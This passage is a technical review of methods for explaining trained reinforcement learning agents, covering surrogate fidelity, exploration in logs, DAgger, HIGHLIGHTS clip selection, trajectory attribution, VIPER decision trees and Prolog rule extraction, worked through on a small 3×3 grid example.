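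These zeros affect measured fidelity. Suppose a surrogate follows the rule "move right, except in column 3, where you move down". It matches the agent in all four cells of the top route, so its fidelity on the agent's trajectories is 100%, with or without weighting by occupancy. But at (2,1), where the agent would move down, the surrogate moves right into the pit, so its fidelity over all seven cells is 86%.

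Both figures are correct. The first is relevant if the agent always starts at (1,1) and nothing disturbs it, and the second if someone might start it elsewhere. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that an error rate weighted by occupancy can miss errors in states the agent rarely visits.

### Whether exploration was on

Suppose the agent still takes a random action 10% of the time, choosing evenly among the four. At the start it moves right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025. Moving up or left leaves it at the start, because the edge blocks it, so it tries again until it goes right or down. The chance that it leaves by going down is 0.025 / (0.925 + 0.025), or 2.6%, which is about 26 in 1,000 episodes.

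Those 26 episodes are useful because they show what the agent does on the left route, which would expose the surrogate's mistake at (2,1). But about 53 of the 1,000 episodes end in the pit, and the average return is about 0.63, compared with 0.729 for the greedy agent. Someone who didn't know exploration was on could conclude that the agent is careless near the pit. They might also think it has a strong but not absolute preference for the top route, when it values both routes equally.

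This noise is easy to remove from cells that the agent visits often, because its most frequent action there is almost certainly the greedy one. If a cell appears only once, the recorded action has a 7.5% chance of not being the greedy one. The log is therefore least reliable for the rarely visited cells, which exploration was supposed to reveal.

Recording whether exploration was on takes little effort, and researchers who train agents often separate data collected with exploration from data collected without it. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) plots a DQN's return during training separately from its return in test episodes with greedy actions. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) sends agents back to the start at random during training and turns off both exploration and resetting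 for its tests. Resetting alone changes which states an agent visits, so a log should record it too.

Some agents are designed to choose actions at random. Garrido-Merchán's agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing them by Q-value. Always taking the most probable action gives a different policy, called the greedy policy, which may earn more or less reward than the original. An explanation of such an agent has to make clear which of the two policies it describes, and Garrido-Merchán's describes the greedy one.

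### Random starts, DAgger and a full census

The simplest way to widen coverage is to start episodes in random states, as Bewley and Lawry did with their simulated car. In the 3×3 grid, two greedy episodes are enough to cover all seven cells if one starts at (1,1) and the other at (2,1). A researcher who chose starting cells at random would need 10.5 episodes on average to get both. Random starts require a simulator that can be set to any state. They also change the occupancy, so the data can show what the agent does at (2,1) but not that it normally never goes there.

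*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", collects data from the states that the surrogate visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) devised it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to train programs that imitate an expert, for example in a kart-racing game. When DAgger is used for explanation, the agent takes the expert's place. The researcher first fits a surrogate to the agent's own trajectories, then runs the surrogate and records the action the agent would have taken in each state the surrogate visited. The researcher adds these states and actions to the data and fits a new surrogate to all of it. After several rounds, the researcher keeps the surrogate that does best on separate test data.

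This is meant to stop errors from compounding. A surrogate that makes one mistake may end up in states for which it has no data, and then make many more. If it errs in a fraction ε of the agent's states, the extra penalty over an episode of T steps can be as high as T²ε. With one error in 1,000 states and 100 steps, that is 10, out of a maximum penalty of 100 per episode. If the surrogate errs equally rarely in the states it visits itself, and each error adds at most 1 to the total penalty, the limit is Tε, or 0.1 in this example.

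But DAgger wouldn't correct the surrogate in the 3×3 grid. When it starts at (1,1), the surrogate goes right, right, down, down, like the agent. It never visits (2,1), so DAgger never queries the agent's action there. This is fine if the surrogate only has to perform well from the usual start, but not if people will read its rule as a description of the whole policy.

In a full *census*, a researcher queries the agent for its action in every state that any policy could reach. To find these states, the researcher begins with the starting states, adds every state that any action could lead to, and repeats until nothing new appears. A census of the 3×3 grid takes seven queries. Garrido-Merchán ran one for a task with 16,944 reachable states, in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The method also keeps ordinary trajectories, since a census alone doesn't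 show how often the agent visits each state.

Querying the agent in every state requires query access, known transitions, and a manageable number of states. The 100×100 grid with ten doors has about 10 million states, few enough for a computer to query. Atari games have far too many. Garrido-Merchán uses DAgger for tasks too large to enumerate.

### Watching and asking

Verma and colleagues go furthest in choosing their own data. They want to learn a model of what each of an agent's actions requires and changes. For a delivery robot, loading a package may require the truck and the package to be in the same place. Even two actions and five facts about the world allow more than 280 million such models.

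Their program takes two candidate models that differ in one detail and looks for a plan for which they predict different outcomes. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator, and the program discards any candidate that the result contradicts. It begins with very incomplete models, so rejecting one also rules out every more detailed model built on it. In ten standard planning tasks, it needed between 17 and 535 queries. It also found the correct model when the simulator returned only images, in two tasks including Sokoban.

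For comparison, the researchers gave randomly generated recordings to FAMA, a program that learns such models from recordings. FAMA sometimes got close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept going up and down, which made it hard to know when to stop. Well-chosen recordings might have produced better results.

The models describe what the agent can do but not what it will choose to do. In the 3×3 grid, we could learn from them that moving right from (1,1) leads to (1,2), but not that the agent prefers this to moving down. The same idea also works for choices. If we place the agent at (2,1) once and watch its next move, we learn what it chooses there, which we could not learn from a thousand greedy episodes.

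If the agent trained only on the top route, its four Q-values at (2,1) are all 0, and it will take whichever action comes first in its list. The query correctly gives the action the agent would take there, but that action doesn't reflect anything the agent has learned about the cell.

### What unlimited watching could settle

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) studies how much an observer can learn from trajectories alone. It proves its theorems for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) restates the results for *grid agents*, which read and write symbols on an endless two-dimensional grid. At each step, the observer sees the symbol the agent reads, the symbol it writes and where it moves, but not its internal state.

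An observer can list all possible machines in order of size and always guess the first one that fits everything seen so far. A theorem shows that if every relevant input eventually appears, the guess will be wrong only finitely many times and will then produce the right output for all those inputs. The observer must see more than inputs and final outputs, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn all computable functions from those alone.

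The other theorem is that there is no general way to calculate how much data is enough, even for someone who has the machine's full description and can pick the most helpful examples. The observer also gets no signal when the guess becomes right, and the search takes impractically long for all but very small machines.

The observer needs more data because the agent's own moves determine what it reads next. If the observer could feed the agent any sequence of symbols, the data required would grow only polynomially with the number of internal states. This is a mathematical version of the advantage that Verma and colleagues get from asking questions.

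Neither theorem is about reinforcement learning. Grid agents have no rewards, and the observer must know in advance what kind of machine it is watching, which black-box access doesn't guarantee. The Q-learner in the 3×3 grid is also a much easier case because it has no memory between steps, so a census of seven queries fully determines its greedy policy. The theorems matter more for agents like the Sokoban solver that Bush and colleagues studied, whose memory could lead it to act differently in the same position.

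In practice, far less data can be enough if the agent follows a simple procedure. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on recordings of grid agents doing arithmetic. For binary addition, a network trained on 25 recordings, with numbers of at most three digits, correctly added numbers with 5,000 digits. They then extracted a readable controller from the network and proved that it behaves exactly like the original agent. But they had designed the original agents by hand to follow simple rules, which a trained DQN may not do.

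### From raw states to named features

A person can follow records that identify cells by row and column. But a DQN that plays Atari receives only pixel values, and someone has to translate these into terms such as "facing the door" before an explanation can include them. A term that is either true or false in a given state is called a *predicate*.

Usually the researcher or the user chooses the predicates. Bewley and Lawry assume that every feature has a plain meaning. Verma and colleagues ask the user to list and define the predicates, and for the tasks with images they wrote a classifier to detect each one. In STACHE, the user's choice of features also determines which states count as similar.

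Garrido-Merchán's predicates for another key-and-door task include "facing the key" and "carrying the key". Another predicate gives the direction of the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal, which the program finds by searching for a route around the walls. A rule such as "follow the shortest path to the goal" is easy to read because the program computes the path separately. The rule may predict the agent's moves well, but that isn't evidence that the agent searches for paths.

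A poor choice of predicates can make orderly behaviour look random. Suppose the only predicate for the 3×3 grid is "next to the pit". It is true in four cells, and the agent moves right in two of them and down in the other two. With the predicates "pit to the right" and "edge to the right", one rule matches the agent's move in all seven cells: move down if either is true, and otherwise move right.

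Good predicates don't make up for poor coverage. "Pit to the right" is never true on the top route, so a log of greedy episodes contains no evidence for that part of the rule.

### Explaining an agent from logs alone

ProtoX explains a game frame using other frames instead of predicates. Ragodos and colleagues gave it 30,000 state–action pairs from each of four PPO agents: one for Pong, one for the submarine game Seaquest, and two for levels of Super Mario Bros. ProtoX had no access to the agents or the games.

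ProtoX first learns to treat frames as similar if they occur close together in time and the agent took the same action in both. The log must therefore keep the frames in order, but it doesn't need to include rewards. ProtoX then selects a small set of logged frames as *prototypes*, between 12 and 42 per agent. It compares each new frame with every prototype, adds up the evidence for each action, and predicts the action with the most evidence. To explain why Mario jumps at a pipe, it can show earlier frames in which he jumped over a pipe or a hole.

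ProtoX correctly predicted 93% to 96% of the agents' actions on 10,000 further pairs per game. An ordinary neural network trained on the same data, which gives no explanations, reached 95% to 99%. Consecutive frames often have the same action, so the researchers also tested ProtoX on frames where the agent had just changed its action, and it was right 84% to 94% of the time. All these frames came from the agents' own play, so the figures don't measure how well ProtoX would do in situations the agents never reached, as with the surrogate at (2,1).

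Some prototypes are hard to understand without knowing the game. The Seaquest agent fires at enemies before they appear on the screen, so the matching prototype shows a submarine shooting at nothing. ProtoX can't show the user that the agent is anticipating an enemy.

Ragodos and colleagues also trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies at the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal frame with one from the start of the level, where the way ahead was clear, and a heat map showed that the match depended mainly on the sky. They concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. The log doesn't support this, because the heat map shows what ProtoX used to compare the frames, and the agent may have used something else to choose its action. To find out, they needed to change the sky and see whether the agent's action changed.

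## Choosing which moments and episodes to show

Watching a thousand logged episodes is impractical, so some methods explain an agent by showing a few informative parts of its behaviour. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) compare this to explaining how to bake a cake, where people give the key steps and leave out how to crack an egg. Social scientists call this *explanation selection*. Doing it for a trained agent requires deciding what makes a step important enough to show.

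### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most. They score each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For a car, a motorway exit scores high because missing it causes a long delay, while a city turn scores low if taking the next one instead would add almost nothing to the journey.

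The program runs the agent for 50 episodes and keeps a summary of up to five states. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the program saves a clip of 40 steps around each chosen state. It also waits 50 steps before considering another state, to keep clips from overlapping.

A researcher who has a simulator but not the Q-values could estimate the gap by forcing each action in turn and letting the agent continue from there.

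The table gives the scores on the 3×3 grid for an agent that takes the top route. The last column shows a variant from a later study.

| Cell | Highest Q-value | Second highest | Lowest | Highest − lowest | Highest − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), start | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.0729 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0.81 | 0.729 | −1 | 1.81 | 0.081 |
| (1,3) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.09 |
| (2,3) | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 2 | 0.1 |

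A two-state summary drawn from one episode shows (2,3) and (1,2), the cells beside the pit. The start has the lowest score, because even the worst move there lowers the return by only 0.0729. But the start is the only cell on the route where the agent has two equally good moves, and its choice there determines which cells it visits next.

So the score measures how much the agent would lose by making a mistake, not how much we learn about the agent from its choice. Any competent agent avoids the pit. Someone who sees only those two moments will learn that this one does too, but not that another route was just as good. Amir and Amir suggest that people comparing two agents might learn more from states in which the agents act differently. Two agents that break the tie in opposite ways act differently at the start.

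The score also depends heavily on the worst action. At (1,2), moving down is worth 1.81 less than moving right, but the other two moves are worth only 0.081 and 0.154 less. Amir and Amir note that the gap between the best and worst actions may mean little when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

Another limitation is that a poorly trained agent may have misleading Q-values. If the grid agent trained only on the top route, every move it never tried still has a value of 0. The four scores are then 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the harmless corner at (1,3) outranks (1,2).

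A summary can also include the same moment more than once. The greedy agent plays the same episode every time, so (2,3) comes up again on the second run with a score of 2. If we ignore the 50-step wait, it replaces (1,2), and the summary shows (2,3) twice. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. The second visit to (2,3) is then compared with the first and doesn't score higher, so (1,2) stays.

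Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants saw summaries of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better one. In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, perhaps because that agent took more risks early in the game.

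In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds by a further factor of 4.2 for the two most similar agents. It made no significant difference for the other pairs. Participants' confidence often did not match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people cannot tell what a summary has left out.

Blakeman and Mareschal select moments by how hard they were to learn. Their agent combines a deep network with a small memory, which stores states that the network evaluates badly. The closer the current state is to a stored one, the more the agent relies on the memory. After training, they run the agent once and list the memories that contributed more than half of a value estimate, along with the actions taken. In two grid worlds, these short lists seemed to include the essential moves, and new agents learned faster when given one. But the method works only for agents with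 this kind of memory.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

A HIGHLIGHTS clip shows what the agent did but not which parts of the screen influenced it. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding saliency maps to the clips helps people understand an agent better. They trained three DQNs on the Atari version of Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They made the maps by tracing the chosen action's Q-value back through the network to the pixels, which requires the network's weights.

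They also changed the importance score to the highest Q-value minus the second highest. This version of the game has nine actions, and the agents had neglected some of them so much that the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. In the 3×3 grid, the new score no longer reflects the danger of the pit, because stepping into it is never the second-best move. The start scores exactly 0, so this version of the method is even less likely to show the choice of route.

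Huber and colleagues divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player in each pair of agents.

| Clips shown | Average strategy score | Better agent chosen |
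|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing better clips significantly improved the strategy score, both with and without maps. It also helped people choose the better agent, but this difference was significant only without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either measure. The rise from 54% to 65% was close to significant (p = 0.062), as was an improvement in people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies when they saw maps with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088).

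Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. A check by Huber and colleagues also showed that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the network's last layers, and so did not distinguish well between actions. A map could show that the area around Pac-Man mattered, but not why the agent went left rather than right. The study therefore does not show whether better maps would help.

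### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole episodes in order to explain why an agent took one path rather than another. They multiply the Q-value gap in each state by a *goal-affinity* term, which is larger in states with values close to that of the goal. The score of a trajectory is the average over its steps:

I(τ) = average of [ max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ] × | V(s) / V(goal) |

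V(s) is the value of state s. The researchers also tried other terms, including one for how decisively the policy favours an action, but this one worked best.

Clifford and colleagues collect episodes from throughout training, both good and bad, and score them with the trained agent's value estimates. From the top few, they pick the episode with the best outcome. Then, at each step of that episode, they force the agent to take a different action and let it follow its own policy afterwards. If all these counterfactual rollouts turn out worse, the comparison shows what the agent would have lost by leaving its path. They leave it to future work to run rollouts only from the most critical states.

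The tests used PPO agents in two simulated tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the five top-ranked episodes averaged 68.8 steps, compared with 70.0 for the top five ranked by the Q-value gap alone. The difference was much larger in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. The top five episodes had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. With the gap alone, the average reward was 117 and all five episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

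In both tasks, every rollout from the episode the new method chose did worse than the episode itself, taking longer in Acrobot and earning less reward in LunarLander. Some rollouts from the episode chosen by the gap alone did better than the original.

In the 3×3 grid, a high-scoring episode can still be a bad one. If we set the goal's value to 1, the highest state value in the grid, the top route scores 0.92. Bumping into the wall once at (2,3) before finishing raises the score to 1.13, because the average then includes a second visit to a high-scoring cell. The score also doesn't depend on which action the agent takes in each state, so an episode that goes right, right, down and then left into the pit also scores 0.92. Picking the episode with the best outcome from the top few corrects this only if a good episode is among them.

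The rollouts are more informative. Forcing the agent down at the start leads to the left route and the same return of 0.729, so the rollouts reveal a tie that the Q-value gap does not show. Forcing it down at (1,2) gives a return of −0.9. These comparisons require a simulator but no Q-values.

Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that ranking is less useful for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its episodes are equally good. In the 3×3 grid, the episodes are identical, so they can't be ranked. The paper also doesn't test whether the comparisons help people.

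### Finding the training episodes behind a decision

Another approach is to select the past experience that led the agent to act as it does. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The method requires access to those recordings.

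Ideally, the researchers would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data changes the agent's action in a given state. But even 60 trajectories have more than a quintillion possible subsets, and each would require training a new agent. They therefore group similar trajectories and remove one group at a time:

1. **Encode the trajectories.** A neural network for sequences turns each observation, action and reward into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory.
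2. **Cluster them.** A standard algorithm groups trajectories with similar vectors and chooses the number of clusters.
3. **Summarise the data.** The vectors of all the trajectories combine into one vector for the full data set. The researchers make another such vector for the data without each cluster.
4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, they train a new agent on all the other data, with the same settings and starting weights.
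5. **Compare decisions.** In the state to be explained, they find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, they choose the one whose training data changed least, judging by the vectors from step 3. The cluster missing from that agent's data is the explanation.

Suppose the training data for the 3×3 grid form three clusters: episodes along the top route, episodes along the left route, and falls into the pit. The original agent breaks the tie at the start by moving right. Removing the left-route episodes or the falls from the training data would not change this move, but removing the top-route episodes would make the agent move down. The method therefore attributes the move right to the top-route episodes. This is correct, but it does not show that the left-route episodes supported moving down just as strongly, or that a tie-breaking rule determined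 the agent's choice.

Removing one cluster at a time can also miss a cause. If two clusters both contain top-route episodes, removing either one may change nothing. All the new agents then tie with a difference of zero, and the rule in step 5 still selects the cluster whose removal changes the data least.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a larger grid with walls, lava and several goals, using 60 trajectories that formed ten clusters. Removing any one cluster changed the agent's move in only 2% to 14% of states. Three clusters received all the attributions, with shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Removing the cluster with the 50% share changed the data least, so some of that share could come from states where no removal changed the agent's move.

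Removing a cluster of falls into lava changed 14% of moves, as many as removing any other cluster, but this cluster was never chosen as the explanation. The tie-break is probably why, since removing this cluster changed the data more than removing most of the others. Removing a cluster of journeys through the middle of the grid to a goal had the largest effect on the estimated return from the start, lowering it from 0.306 to 0.286.

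In one example, some of the trajectories used to explain a move never passed through the agent's current cell. This is plausible because value spreads backwards during learning.

The researchers also asked ten people who knew the grid to choose the trajectory that best explained a move, and they chose the method's answer 70% of the time. In another task, nine people judged one of the method's trajectories relevant but often rated another no higher than a random one. These results measure how well the method agrees with people's expectations, which may be wrong about what influenced the agent.

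The results for the Atari game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Removing any one of eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states. This makes it hard to attribute a particular action to a particular behaviour, because retraining on slightly different data might change most actions anyway. Removing the same number of random trajectories as in each cluster would have helped to test this, but the paper reports no such control.

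Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *’Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories’*, later attempted to reproduce the original paper's main claims. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute actions to shorter segments rather than whole trajectories, because a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to agents that collect their own data while learning. This is harder because removing an early episode could change the agent's next actions and therefore all its later data.

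### Agents with several objectives

Some agents have to balance conflicting objectives, such as moving fast and saving energy. The user sets a weight for each, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to match. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts trajectory attribution to find which behaviours produce the balance.

TREX uses trajectories from the finished agent, so it doesn't need the original training data. For each set of weights, the researchers record 25 episodes, cut them into overlapping 20-step pieces, and cluster the pieces. They then train a smaller agent to imitate the original using all the pieces, and further imitations that each leave out one cluster. For each objective, they calculate the relative fall in return:

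ΔR = (return with all clusters − return without the cluster) / return with all clusters

The cluster's attribution score is |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights. It is high when removing the cluster shifts the balance between the objectives.

They tested TREX on three simulated robots. The clearest results came from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with equal weights on speed and energy saving:

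| Data for the imitation | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, the imitation ran faster and saved less energy. This fits the recordings, in which the robot takes small, slow hops in cluster 0. Cluster 2 contains long, fast strides, and removing it had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 also contains long, fast strides, but the imitation ran faster without it, which is harder to explain. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any one cluster changed each return by at most 5%.

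A cluster can be important and still have a low attribution score. In a task where a four-legged robot earns separate rewards for distance along two axes, removing one cluster reduced both returns by 13% to 14%. The robot moves diagonally in that cluster, which earns both rewards. With equal weights, the two losses almost cancel, leaving a score of 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues note that a fall in both returns could also mean the remaining training data were poor, so they used the recordings to check their interpretation.

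TREX explains the original agent only if the imitation behaves like it, and the two sometimes differ considerably. For a swimming robot with a weight of 0.25 on distance, the original agent's distance return was 51 and the imitation's was 70. Removing a cluster changed the imitation's return by between 4 and 19 points, so even the largest effect was about the same size as the 19-point gap between the two agents.

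## Rebuilding the policy as trees, rules and logic programs

TREX trains imitations of an agent to measure what each cluster of behaviour contributes. Other methods train a readable imitation, or surrogate, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, and offer it as an explanation of the whole policy. How much the surrogate explains depends on how closely it matches the agent, and in which states.

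### Fitting a tree to the agent's choices

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on a state, such as whether the column is 3 or higher. Each branch ends in a *leaf*, which gives an action. To fit a tree to an agent, a program takes the recorded states as inputs and the agent's actions as the correct outputs. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, tries every available test and splits the states using the one that best separates the actions. It then splits each of the two groups the same way, until every group contains a single action or the tree reaches a size limit.

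CART measures how mixed a group is by its *Gini impurity*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. In the 3×3 grid, an agent that moves right twice and then down twice leaves four records, with an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. A split at column 3 puts both right moves in one group and both down moves in the other, which brings the impurity to 0. A split at row 2 leaves two right moves and one down move together, for an average impurity of 0.33. CART chooses the column split, and the finished tree moves the agent right in columns 1 and 2 and down in column 3.

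This surrogate, which enters the pit from (2,1), has a fidelity of 100% over the four visited cells but only 6 out of 7 over all cells. CART fitted its data correctly, since no record contradicts the rule. When the data include all seven cells, a tree with four leaves reproduces every choice. It needs two more tests, which pick out the first two columns of row 2 and assign them the action "down".

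### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

A decision tree small enough to read will often choose the wrong action in some states, and some of these errors matter more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, which concentrates on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. VIPER uses the trained agent, for example a DQN, as the tree's teacher and weights each state by the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same score to choose clips.

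VIPER uses these weights in a DAgger loop, in which the teacher labels the states that each successive tree visits. Before fitting each new tree with CART, VIPER samples states from all the data collected so far, with probability proportional to their weights.

Suppose the data contain each of the seven cells of the 3×3 grid once, so that each makes up 14% of the unweighted data. VIPER gives (2,1) a weight of 1.81 because moving right from there leads into the pit, and this raises its share of the sample to about 23%. The start's share drops to 1% because even the worst move there lowers the return only slightly. But weighting can't add a missing state, so if every episode starts at (1,1), neither VIPER nor plain DAgger ever records (2,1).

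Bastani and colleagues also show that counting disagreements with the teacher can rank the worse of two surrogates higher. In a T-step task they constructed, a policy that always moves left disagrees with the teacher in only about 1/T of the states it visits but earns no reward. One that always moves right disagrees in a much larger share of states but earns almost as much reward as the teacher.

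"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves that a policy trained with a weighted form of DAgger has a return at most about Tε below its teacher's, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the average weighted error in training. The earlier bound for DAgger has an extra factor, which can grow with T if one wrong action forfeits all later reward. However, the proof needs a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so the bound motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee its results.

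In the experiments, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly in cart-pole, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, the trees received a symbolic description of the state instead of pixels.

These trees were built mainly to make proofs possible. In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a screen with a paddle at the bottom. The ball's motion and the tree both follow linear formulas within separate regions, so a solver can check all starting positions in the upper half of the screen together and establish whether the ball always returns there within 40 steps. The solver first found a starting position from which the tree lost, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed this.

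*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that any method that copies an agent into a tree will produce a tree that performs badly if no tree approximates the agent well.

### Trees that also predict returns and movement

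A tree fitted only to actions puts two states in the same leaf even if one is much closer to success. TripleTree, which Bewley and Lawry tested on the simulated car, avoids this by scoring each possible split on how much it reduces the mixture of actions, the variance of the returns that followed, and the variance of the changes in state. It divides each reduction by the corresponding figure for the whole data set to put them on a common scale, then adds them up using weights the user chooses.

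For the four records from the 3×3 grid, splitting at column 3 removes all of the mixture in actions, 80% of the variance in returns and all of the variance in state changes. With equal weights of one third, the score is 0.93. A tree fitted only to actions would stop there, but TripleTree can continue because the returns within each leaf still differ. Its next split separates (1,3), with a return of 0.9, from (2,3), with a return of 1, although the agent moves down in both.

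The tree also records how long the agent spends in a leaf before moving to another. From the leaf for columns 1 and 2, the agent always moves to (1,3), after two steps.

Bewley and Lawry also grew a tree from 100,000 records of a LunarLander agent. They drew maps and typical paths from its 450 leaves, which few people would read one by one. These showed that the agent took a wider path when it approached from the right and occasionally missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground into position. The task is symmetrical, so this was a quirk of the agent. The agent had the highest score in the public collection it came from, so its score alone would not have drawn attention to the problem.

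### From a trained agent to a Prolog program

The column rule works on only one size of map. On a 4×4 grid with the goal in the far corner, it would take the agent right to column 3 and down to the bottom edge, where the agent would keep trying to move down forever. A rule about relations, such as "move down if there is an edge to the right", would still take the agent to the goal.

Garrido-Merchán extracts rules of this second kind and writes them in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Each rule, or *clause*, has an action and the conditions for taking it, and the program uses the first clause whose conditions hold. The teacher is a PPO agent, but the program imitates only its greedy actions, so the method should work equally well with a DQN.

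In *extraction*, the first of the method's three stages, the researcher tallies the teacher's actions and uses rollouts to estimate how often the teacher visits each state.

In *induction*, a search program builds the list one clause at a time. It looks for a clause that applies to many of the remaining states and gives the teacher's action in most of them, counting frequently visited states more heavily. It can add up to three conditions to make a clause more specific. A clause may contain a variable, so that "move in direction D if the path to the key begins in direction D" replaces four rules. The last clause has no conditions, so the list always gives an action. Three clauses using the predicates "pit to the right" and "edge to the right" are enough for the 3×3 grid.

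In *expansion*, the algorithm edits the program to improve on the teacher. It adds, reorders or deletes clauses, calculates the exact return after each edit, and keeps an edit only if the return rises by at least a fixed amount. The process must end because the return has a maximum. The aim is no longer to imitate the teacher, so an edit that raises the return may make the program behave less like it.

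Garrido-Merchán first tested the method on the key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states. Fifteen teachers trained until their greedy policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, and another fifteen stopped early. For the fully trained teachers, induction alone produced six-clause programs that always succeeded and achieved the best possible return, 0.812, so there was nothing for expansion to add.

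The teachers that stopped early produced much weaker programs, with a typical return of 0.603. After at most two edits each, all fifteen programs always succeeded, and fourteen reached the best possible return. All fifteen also beat the original PPO agents, by 0.10 on average.

One of the expanded programs has these main rules:

- If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
- If standing on the key, pick it up.
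- Otherwise, walk to the key.
- If next to the door with the key, open the door.
- If carrying the key, walk to the door.

Reading the rules can also reveal a fault. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weaker programs to Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it to find out why they failed. Claude identified a condition that left the agent stuck beside the door without the key. It then wrote four edits, which all passed the test for a higher return and brought the three programs to the best possible return. The automatic search had found equally good repairs, but only after evaluating 57 to 98 candidates per program.

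### Bounding the lost return

Fidelity counts disagreements without measuring their cost. Garrido-Merchán's analysis relates the two through the *advantage*, A(s, a), which is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following the surrogate, compared with following the surrogate throughout. The return of the agent minus that of the surrogate is exactly

difference = [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ d(s) A(s, agent's action in s),

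where the sum runs over all states in which the two disagree, and d(s) is the agent's discounted occupancy. States where they agree contribute nothing, because the agent's action is then the one the surrogate would have taken anyway.

If no single reward is larger than R in size, no advantage can exceed 2R / (1 − γ). Putting this maximum in every term gives a simple bound:

lost return ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

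Here ε is the share of disagreements, weighted by the agent's occupancy.

Suppose that episodes in the 3×3 grid start at (1,1) or (2,1) with equal probability. The column rule disagrees with the agent only at (2,1), which has an occupancy of 0.05, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10. This bound is uninformative because every return in the grid lies between −1 and 1, so no surrogate could lose more than 2. The actual loss is 0.905, because in the half of episodes that start at (2,1), the agent gets 0.81 and the surrogate gets −1.

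A second surrogate copies the agent everywhere except at the start, where it moves down. Like the first, it agrees with the agent in six of seven cells, and the occupancy of the start is also 0.05, so the bound is again 10. But this surrogate loses nothing, because both routes are equally good.

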